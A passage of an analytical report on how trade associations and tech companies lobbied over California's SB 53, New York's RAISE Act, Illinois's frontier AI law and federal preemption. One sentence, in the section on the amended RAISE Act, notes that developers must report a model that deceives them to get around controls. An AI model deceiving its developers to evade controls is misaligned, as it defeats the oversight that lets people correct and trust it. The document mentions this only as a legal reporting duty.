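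The reduction in fines was smaller than press reports of a cut from $10 million to $1 million suggest. In the July version of the bill, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. The maximum for the first time was already $1 million. A developer that unknowingly published a document late, and endangered nobody, faced a fine of at most $10,000, which it could avoid by correcting a first violation within 30 days.

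SB 53 replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million and removed the chance to correct a mistake. The amount must still depend on the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document. But the coalition had a point when it complained in September about a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error", because legislators had moved further from its position on minor violations.

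### The revenue threshold

The Assembly committee's list of cuts also includes the higher revenue threshold, which CalChamber's coalition had not asked for. The coalition argued against using a developer's size at all.

The 8 July version of the bill covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. On 17 July, legislators added a second condition, revenue above $100 million, to spare smaller startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules. In September, legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but kept a few basic duties for smaller frontier developers.

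In both letters, the coalition argued that a law should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, as it had argued about SB 1047. It quoted Newsom's veto message and the experts' warning about thresholds based on developer size. After the threshold rose, it still objected that the bill would overlook risky models from smaller companies. The amendment therefore moved the bill away from both the coalition's stated position and the experts' advice.

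The change may still have addressed somebody's concerns. Developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained the most, and their investors would have had reason to ask for it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google gained nothing directly as developers, because their revenues far exceed both figures. If anything, the change lightened the duties of some of their smaller competitors.

CalChamber's coalition seems to have known that its members disagreed about such questions. A heading in its July letter refers to "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and warns legislators against giving anyone a competitive advantage. Objecting to all size thresholds might have suited a divided membership, since the members didn't have to agree on a number. The demand was also hard to meet, because nobody had a reliable way to measure a model's risk in advance. The coalition didn't offer one, although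 it suggested that the bill could anticipate future national or international benchmarks.

### Who was responsible for the cuts

Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is good evidence that opponents influenced the text, but it doesn't show which ones, and the associations were not the only organisations negotiating.

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided technical help. On 27 August, two days before the Appropriations Committee released the bill, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating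 with opponents in the technology industry.

The reporters tried to learn more, but Wiener said a few days after the vote that he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to name the people behind individual edits. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but, according to the San Francisco Public Press, withheld direct communications with Wiener's office under a legal exemption it didn't have to use.

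Newsom's office had strong leverage because Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto and needed the governor's signature for this one. Newsom also had economic reasons to prefer a lighter law. The California Governor's Office (2025) noted in its signing announcement that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were based in the state.

Individual companies also lobbied Wiener directly. In July, Wiener wrote to several AI companies to ask for suggestions, according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers who might reveal trade secrets or embarrass the companies unfairly. Gandhi thought these concerns deserved to be taken seriously.

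OpenAI told Newsom in a letter that the state should accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with its own rules. SB 53 now lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is roughly as strict as California's, or stricter. That is much less than OpenAI wanted, but closer to its request than to anything in the associations' letters.

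The cost to the state may explain some of the cuts. The Senate's floor analysis repeats an estimate that the attorney general's department would need eight new staff at about $2 million a year, which its existing budget could not cover. The September amendments moved incident reports to another office and ended the attorney general's role in redefining who the bill covers. An appropriations committee could have wanted both changes without any lobbying.

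The experts' report supported less detailed disclosure of security measures and a focus on the risks that AI adds, so Wiener could have made those changes on the experts' advice alone. But the report also favoured protecting contractors and having independent checks on developers, although much of what the committee quoted about checks concerned outsiders testing models rather than yearly audits of compliance. Pressure from companies, their associations or the governor's office is therefore a much better explanation than the report for the removal of contractor protections and yearly audits.

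Two other changes match nothing in the associations' letters. The final law does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, and it overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The share exclusion would matter to any developer with shareholders, because bad news can easily cut a large company's market value by $1 billion. Somebody probably asked for both changes in private, possibly a company, an association or a public official.

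The evidence that the associations influenced the bill is therefore strongest where the new wording closely follows their letters, as it does for the definitions and the transparency reports. They also got the change they asked for on audits, but others may have asked for it too. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Microsoft requested any of the changes. Either company could have done so through an association or in a private meeting, and the bill's text would look the same.

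### The governor's signature

In a letter of 12 August, before the final vote, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him "in their current form". CTA praised his earlier veto of SB 1047 and warned that enacting any of the five bills would probably lower California's place in CTA's own ranking of innovation-friendly states.

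CTA's main specific complaint about SB 53 was the audits, which legislators removed within a month. CTA still remained on the list of opponents. It may have wanted a veto anyway because it thought Congress should handle the subject, or it may not have updated its position in time.

In September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took a milder position, telling legislators that recent amendments had made "meaningful improvements" and asking for more changes instead of the bill's defeat. In 2024, CalChamber had insisted that no amount of clarification could fix SB 1047. The associations could reasonably have considered SB 53 acceptable, and Newsom faced much weaker organised opposition when he signed it on 29 September.

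Chamber of Progress kept criticizing the law after the signing, describing it as "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship in California, according to IAPP. That description is hard to reconcile with how few companies the law covers. KQED expressed nearly the opposite view in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Citing Politico, IAPP noted that technology lobbying groups had resisted SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta had not publicly opposed it. In his signing message, Newsom urged legislators to watch for federal rules and align California's law with them if necessary. He also called the law a blueprint for places beyond California. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act by then, and the associations that had failed to stop it were still lobbying Governor Hochul.

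## New York's RAISE Act: from joint letters to a rewritten law

The bill waiting for Governor Hochul was stricter than California's SB 53, mainly because it would have barred companies from releasing models that were too dangerous. Trade associations spent the second half of 2025 asking her to veto it. She signed it in December, on condition that legislators replace almost all of it with wording close to SB 53's.

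### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, put duties only on "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The term also covered any model whose developer had spent more than $5 million training it to imitate a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation.

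Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and give state officials a nearly complete one on request. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also needed safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing serious crimes on its own.

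The bill prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described this as a ban on releasing a model that failed the company's own tests, but the bill's wording was broader. A developer whose tests found nothing could still have broken the rule if a court later judged the risk unreasonable. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, each company sets its own thresholds. Bores claimed that he was asking for less than the companies had promised, which fits most of the bill's other clauses but is hard to accept for this one.

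Developers had to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The theft of a model's weights counted as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

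The bill had no equivalent of SB 1047's duties on computing clusters, so renting out computing power created no obligations. But the release ban could still have affected cloud companies, because it covered "a frontier model", not only the developer's own. If Amazon had counted as a large developer because of its Nova models, the ban could have applied to the Claude models it resells through Bedrock. None of the associations raised this in the public letters and statements described below.

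It isn't clear that either Amazon or Microsoft had trained a model large enough to be covered. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists Microsoft's Copilot among the covered models, but Copilot is a product that relied largely on OpenAI's models, so the listing is weak evidence that Microsoft's own models were covered.

### The letters of May and June

On 12 May 2025, the R Street Institute and eight other signatories sent a joint letter to the legislature's four party leaders, which R Street published as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The others were Chamber of Progress, SIIA, BSA, CCIA, NetChoice, Engine, TechFreedom and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed as an individual. TechNet did not sign. Microsoft belonged to BSA that year, and Amazon to CCIA and probably SIIA, so each company was paying at least one association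 that signed.

The signatories objected to yearly independent audits and to fines tied to a company's computing budget and headcount, neither of which is in the bill that passed. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the sponsors had removed the audits and protections for whistleblowers in an earlier amendment. Bores said the whistleblower protections were cut because New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct. The letter may have led the sponsors to drop the audits, or the signatories may have been reading an old version. Even DWT's summary of the signed act lists a yearly independent audit, though the act contains none.

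The AI Alliance Association sent the next letter on 10 June, on behalf of what it called the open source AI community. In its summary of the letter, the AI Alliance predicted that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open source models in New York. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June.

On 13 June, BSA published a statement complaining about a rushed legislative process. It mentioned that the RAISE Act was on its way to Hochul, but the complaint was about the New York AI Act, a separate bill on high-risk uses of AI (BSA, 2025). The May letter is much better evidence of BSA's position on RAISE.

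On 17 June, two associations asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA (2025) warned that it would make developers liable for uses they could not control and would "ban standard safeguards" that protect open AI research, meaning the legal protections developers use to manage that risk. The passed text has no such ban and expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. CCIA, too, may have been working from an earlier version of the bill.

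In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), NetChoice gave five reasons for a veto, including a patchwork of state laws, liability for misuse and vague standards. The letter cited the version of the bill that had passed.

Tech:NYC, the only association known to have had both Amazon and Microsoft as members that year, was milder. In its statement of 18 June, Tech:NYC (2025) called the RAISE Act and several other bills "well-intentioned" but said they would burden startups and keep industries such as finance and medicine from adopting AI. It said the legislation "misses the mark", but it left more room for a deal by offering to keep working with policymakers and not explicitly asking for a veto.

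### How well the objections hold up

The May signatories complained that New York would be regulating developers nationwide, regardless of their "direct business ties to New York". The passed text covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a developer with no users or operations there would have been exempt. MultiState thinks this clause could help New York defend the law against claims that it interferes with interstate commerce. But no major developer would want to give up New York's customers, and few would build a separate model for them, so the law would still have influenced products sold everywhere, as California's does.

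The complaint about liability for other people's misuse was weaker. Both the joint letter and NetChoice's compared developers to a car manufacturer that has to answer for its customers' driving. Under the bill, harm caused by another person counted against a developer only if three conditions were met:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities;
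- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The bill also created no right for victims to sue. Hedger quoted the words "reasonably foreseeable" as an example of the unfair burden on developers, but the bill uses them only in the passage that limits developers' responsibility.

Hedger had a better point about vagueness. A developer had to decide what risk was "unreasonable" before release, with up to $10 million at stake and no court ruling to guide it. The decision was harder for a company that published its model's weights, because it couldn't withdraw the model later. The AI Alliance's prediction that open releases would stop was speculative, but the release ban did give developers reason to be cautious.

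The associations also presented the bill as a threat to startups. The joint letter mentioned New York's more than 2,000 AI startups, but very few startups anywhere spend $100 million on training frontier models. When another opponent cited a figure of 9,000 startups, Mowshowitz replied in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything.

Supporters also overstated the bill's reach. They valued the distillation clause because they thought it would cover DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained models by distillation. But the bill's duties applied only to large developers, and a company that had distilled a model for $5 million counted as one only if its total spending on frontier models exceeded $100 million. The clause would have covered large developers' cheaper models, and perhaps DeepSeek if it had spent far more than $5 million.

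The signatories' last main argument was that supporters had shown no benefit that would justify the bill's burden. There was little direct evidence that published safety protocols prevent catastrophes, and it is hard to see how there could be, since none of the catastrophes in the bill had happened. The associations' forecasts of lost innovation were just as hard to test. Their argument was also in tension with the voluntary commitments, in which many of the same companies had agreed that testing and publishing safety plans were worthwhile.

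NetChoice's free speech objection is unresolved. Hedger argued that requiring companies to describe how they would reduce harm compels speech, and cited a 2024 appeals court ruling in NetChoice's favour over a California law on websites. The objection applies equally to the rewritten act, which still requires developers to publish such descriptions.

### The autumn campaigns

Industry groups kept lobbying against the RAISE Act after the summer. Chamber of Progress told Hochul in a letter quoted by Transformer that the bill "lacks a clear policy rationale". In November, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that tech groups were now pressing the governor to reject the bill. It named NetChoice and the American Innovators Network among the groups that had lobbied unsuccessfully against it in the legislature.

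The American Innovators Network is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and represents startups, which it calls "Little Tech". Transformer found that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms in 2025. One contract included "hyperlocal activation services", such as online petitions and recruiting local people. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times.

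This campaign should not be attributed to the hyperscalers. The American Innovators Network warned on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that the law would hand much of the AI market to "entrenched tech companies", which presumably include Amazon and Microsoft. The group and the hyperscalers' associations both wanted a veto, but for partly opposite reasons.

The AI Alliance ran a separate and much smaller campaign. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. The article focused on the role of the alliance's member universities in the campaign. The alliance was mainly concerned about models that anyone can download, a business in which Amazon and Microsoft have less at stake than Meta, a member of the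 alliance.

Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies a draft a year earlier and another in December 2024, and that some had offered "very substantive engagement". By contrast, he said, California venture capital groups had refused to suggest edits and then paid to defeat the bill. He didn't name the companies that had helped, so Amazon or Microsoft could have been among them.

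The bill also had a lot of support. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favour, and cited polls in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the act.

### Six months on the governor's desk

New York bills don't normally get public hearings, as Mowshowitz noted, but the rest of the RAISE Act's legislative process was public until June. Sponsors published each amended version, outsiders sent letters that reporters could count, and legislators debated the bill and voted on the record. After that, the governor could negotiate changes to the bill outside that process.

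After June, nobody had to publish anything until there was a deal. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that the bill formally reached the governor only in December. The associations seem to have seen the opportunity early. On 23 June, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported that they had asked for vetoes and that Hochul might sign in exchange for changes.

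The delay also helped Hochul raise money for her 2026 re-election campaign. Bores helped host a fundraiser on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. The San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that she also raised money in San Francisco with help from Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill. Dayen (2025), in The American Prospect, cited sources who suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to raise money from both sides. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Since both sides raised money for her, the fundraising doesn't explain why one side did better.

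Hochul sent the sponsors her proposed changes on Tuesday 9 December, and the public learned of them only through leaks. She had replaced the whole bill with the text of SB 53, almost word for word, according to two people who spoke to Transformer (Lapowsky, 2025). Bloomberg Government saw the draft and reported that it removed key provisions the industry had opposed (*NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025).

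Some of the leaks were unreliable on details. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, in Axios, cited an unnamed person as saying that the draft no longer required companies to report security incidents. Dayen's sources said the draft still required reports, but within 15 days instead of 72 hours, as one would expect from a copy of SB 53.

Tech:NYC's part in the draft is uncertain. A representative had told the New York Times that the association wanted the RAISE Act to be more like California's law, and Dayen pointed out that the draft did exactly that. But Lapowsky's sources said that in talks with legislators Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul had gone further than it asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment. Both accounts could be true if the association wanted SB 53's lighter duties and a few clauses from New York's bill.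 In that case, Tech:NYC asked for a bill closer to California's, but the governor or somebody else chose to replace the entire bill.

AI companies and startups had also been urging Hochul to follow SB 53, Axios reported. The same week as the draft, the super PAC Leading the Future launched its first ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. The PAC's funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the group had "scared" Hochul, but had no proof.

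Hochul had about ten days to act, and MultiState reported that she was threatening a veto if the sponsors refused. One source summed up her message as "take it or leave it." The pressure would have worked less well in June, when legislators were still in session and could have passed another version.

### What the sponsors won back

Hochul signed the act as passed on 19 December. In her approval memo, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", much as NetChoice had complained of vague standards in June. Legislators put the agreed changes into a second bill, and the New York State Senate (2026) published its version on 8 January. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described several improvements the sponsors had won on Hochul's draft.

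The table sets out the three texts. The middle column relies on Lapowsky's and Dayen's accounts of the leaked draft.

| | Passed in June, signed unchanged in December 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Amendment, signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Same as draft |
| Distilled models | Count as frontier models if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
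| Release of unreasonably risky models | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Published safety plan | Protocol with "reasonable protections" and detailed test procedures | Framework giving the developer's general approach | Framework describing "in detail" how the developer handles each subject |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Report only after harm | Report only after death or injury |
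| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Takes effect | 90 days after signing | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

The second bill passed its last vote on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original, stricter act was due to take effect on 19 March, so by these dates it was technically in force for eight days.

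The new office may prove to be the sponsors' most important gain. It can make rules and require developers to report or publish more than the act itself demands, where that would help safety and transparency. Large developers must fund the office and register with it every two years. Privately held developers must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of them, which could disclose a hyperscaler's stake in a company like OpenAI to the regulator. SB 53 requires none of this. The office's powers deserve more weight than the San Francisco Public Press gave them when it called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. It found that about 95% of the copied provisions matched California's text.

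The newspaper also went too far in saying that developers would have to report an incident only after people had been hurt or property damaged. Under the amended act, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if it has harmed nobody, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The newspaper was right about stolen weights, though. Gounardes's spokesman said that the senator had written the original rule to close the loophole in California's law, and the December deal reopened it.

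### Which changes the associations had asked for

CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress did not get the veto they wanted, but the rewritten law dropped the release ban, the change that most closely matches the associations' letters. The May signatories had objected to regulating models before release, and Hedger had called "unreasonable risk" too vague.

The amendment also dealt with most of the complaint about misuse. The attorney general can now fine a developer for failing to publish or report something, for misleading statements or for breaking its own framework, but no longer for releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A criminal's use of a model can't by itself lead to a fine under the act. In her memo, Hochul added that a report about a model modified by an unrelated company could explain the limits of the developer's knowledge. The bill introduced in January doesn't include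 this, but it lets developers amend their reports.

Other changes have no clear match in the public letters. None of the associations asked for a revenue threshold, which came with California's text. The threshold spares developers that spend heavily on training before they earn much, but it doesn't help Amazon or Microsoft. The amended act might even cover them sooner, because it has no minimum training cost, and as computing gets cheaper, a model can pass 10^26 operations for well under $100 million. The amendment also exempts Empire AI, the state's university computing project, by name. The May signatories had cited an exemption for Empire AI as a sign that the whole bill was unnecessary.

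Lower fines suited the industry, but the letters had not proposed a figure. The 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations and the new office all went against the wishes of companies that wanted New York to simply copy California's law.

In June, Tech:NYC warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would "squander" New York's lead in AI. But on the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul for her leadership. Its satisfaction is credible because it had publicly asked for something close to this result. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* expressed appreciation for Hochul's amendments but still objected to a growing patchwork of state rules.

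The sponsors also declared victory. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes blamed much of what they had lost on pressure from venture capitalists, particularly Andreessen Horowitz, and didn't mention Amazon or Microsoft. In May 2026 he introduced a bill to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, which was in committee that month, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Bores lost his congressional primary in June to Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted.

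### The thin record on Amazon and Microsoft

Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) identifies Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta as the large technology firms that had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Press coverage of the bill contains no comparable finding about Amazon or Microsoft, but they may also have lobbied on it. On SB 1047, Amazon's outside lobbying firms reported work that the press had barely mentioned. Readers can check the state's public database of lobbying filings by searching for each company and its outside firms under both bill numbers, S6953 and A6453.

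Amazon had the means to lobby in Albany. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Pours Lobbying Dollars Into New York on Tech, Labor Bills* (2023) found that it was spending roughly $60,000 a month to influence New York officials, more than its large technology rivals. Its lobbyists were working on more than a dozen bills and had approached Hochul and at least 20 legislators. But this spending came more than a year before the RAISE Act, and Amazon's warehouses gave it other reasons to lobby.

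Even a filing that named the RAISE Act would probably not show what a company wanted, because New York, like California, doesn't require lobbyists to report whether they supported or opposed a bill. A 2026 proposal, S9557, would change that, and Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) cites Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho as models. For now, the best evidence connecting Amazon and Microsoft to the fight over the RAISE Act is their membership of associations that took part. Both companies belong to Tech:NYC, which wanted a milder law and got one. Microsoft also belongs to BSA, and Amazon to CCIA, which had opposed the bill altogether.

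## After 2025: other states' bills and the campaign for one federal rule

The associations began seeking federal action before they lost in California and New York. CalChamber's coalition argued in 2024 that AI safety was a federal matter, and TechNet asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on state frontier laws months before SB 53 passed. The federal campaign grew as the associations lost more state fights. Lobbying against individual bills had won large amendments, but the bills were still signed into law, while a single act of Congress could preempt all the state laws.

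### What TechNet, Amazon and Microsoft asked for

TechNet asked for a temporary pause when the administration invited ideas for its AI Action Plan. Some companies responded to the same invitation by asking for more than that, and others for less. According to Obsolete, OpenAI wanted pre-emption with a national framework that was "purely voluntary", and Google wanted a unified framework centred on national security. Amazon only complained of a patchwork, and Microsoft didn't mention pre-emption.

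Amazon may have seen no need to ask for a national rule. It belonged to TechNet, which had already asked for one, and a complaint about a patchwork of state laws is hard to read as anything but an argument for a national rule. Microsoft's position is less clear because it was not a TechNet member. Obsolete reported that Microsoft never formally opposed SB 1047, though it said it preferred a national law. If so, The Markup overstated Microsoft's opposition when it grouped the company with the bill's vocal opponents. A company can also prefer a national law without wanting Congress to block state laws in the meantime.

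The evidence that both Amazon and Microsoft wanted to stop the states from regulating AI is the Financial Times report that a lobbyist they shared with Google and Meta was pressing for the ten-year moratorium. The report deserves some weight, but the lobbyist may have been following the instructions of whichever client wanted the moratorium most. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents, and had no obvious reason to flatter Microsoft, told Obsolete that the company's lobbying against state AI safety rules had been "pretty tame" compared with that of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. For Amazon, the report and the company's own submission at least both suggest that it wanted the states stopped.

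Insiders disagreed about where the moratorium came from. The consultant described a coordinated effort by technology companies that faced bills in several states and hoped to make legislators elsewhere hesitate. An industry lobbyist told Obsolete it was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz. The idea seems to go back to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund.

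### The Senate vote and the executive order

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of President Trump's main budget bill. Under the Senate's version, a state that kept regulating AI would lose access to $500 million in new broadband grants, and a state that accepted some of the new money would risk its share of an older $42.5 billion programme. Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general objected, along with Democrats and more than 140 civil society groups. A late change shortened the moratorium from ten years to five, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

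Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. According to the Center for American Progress report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, reports emerged on 17 November that they were considering using the annual defence bill to do so. That attempt also failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) summarises the order, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on the threat of lawsuits and lost grants. Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

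On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) noted that the administration defended the framework by citing "woke" laws in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" might invite legal challenge. The associations now had a president who shared their aim, but there was still no federal statute.

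### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA made its economic case for pre-emption on 28 November 2025, while Congress was considering the defence bill. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, and suggested that the money could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, covered the estimate and named Amazon among the companies CCIA lobbies for.

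The estimate has two parts. The smaller is a $39 billion saving on government payments to consultants, accountants and other professional firms, which Wagener put at $1.3 trillion over ten years. He assumed that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use at these firms by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% productivity gain, and he assumed that competition would make the firms pass all of it on to the government in lower prices.

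The multiplication works only if "20%" means that 20 more workers in every hundred would use AI. If half of workers already used AI and uniform rules raised that number by 20%, the increase would be ten in every hundred, and the saving would be about $20 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He spread the gain over the decade, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of roughly $3.2 trillion. The government normally collects 17.3% of output in taxes, which gives $561 billion.

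Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, but Wagener credited all of it to pre-emption. His table compares a country that pre-empts state laws and gets the full benefit of AI with one that doesn't and gets none. Even CCIA doesn't seem to believe this, since Wagener wrote elsewhere in the same article that without pre-emption "most" of the benefits would arrive after the ten-year period, which implies that some would arrive within it.

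A better estimate would start from the share of AI's benefits that state laws would prevent or delay. If they held back a tenth of those benefits, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion, and if they held back a quarter, about $140 billion. CCIA gives reasons why different state rules might slow adoption, such as higher legal risk and the cost of building features for each state, but it does not measure the effect.

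In CCIA's defence, Wagener used Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of four. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add $4.5 trillion a year by 2035, nearly seven times as much. But even a cautious forecast of AI's effect is not an estimate of how much pre-emption would add.

Wagener had published a much smaller figure six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

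| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in AI use from uniform rules | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Share collected in tax | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

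The total more than doubled even though Wagener had become less optimistic about productivity. Most of the difference comes from how he counted growth. In May he added the same $120 billion of output every year, and in November he let the gain build up. The second method is more sensible if AI raises growth year after year, but a result that depends this much on the method is weak evidence in a budget debate.

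It is also weak evidence about frontier laws. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on all AI-related subjects, and assumed that Congress would displace all such laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers and don't require other businesses to change how they use chatbots.

The associations' claim of conflicting rules is also weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state rules that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but a company can usually handle these by following the strictest one. Schruers later gave a better example, of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. This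 is a real difficulty, but it is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### Illinois and the audits

In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the third state law on frontier models. It closely mirrors California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and called mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that it holds developers to safety commitments while the technology outpaces more prescriptive rules.

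Illinois also added the yearly audits that California had dropped. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the auditor assesses internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the act. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

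Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced the bill on 13 May, and the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5. When the Associated Press asked about the president's threats against state laws, she replied that Illinois was "pretty independent", as Fortune (2026) reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

TechNet, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress all objected. TechNet had warned against making Illinois a "compliance outlier", according to Capitol News Illinois. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) also quoted the American Innovators Network, the startup group from the New York fight, which called the audits expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. Such companies are unlikely to meet the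 law's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

NetChoice (2026) told a House committee on 26 May that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million. It asked legislators to reject the bill or at least remove the audits, and later asked Pritzker to veto it. It also claimed that the bill would prohibit releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Neither California's law nor New York's amended law contains such a ban.

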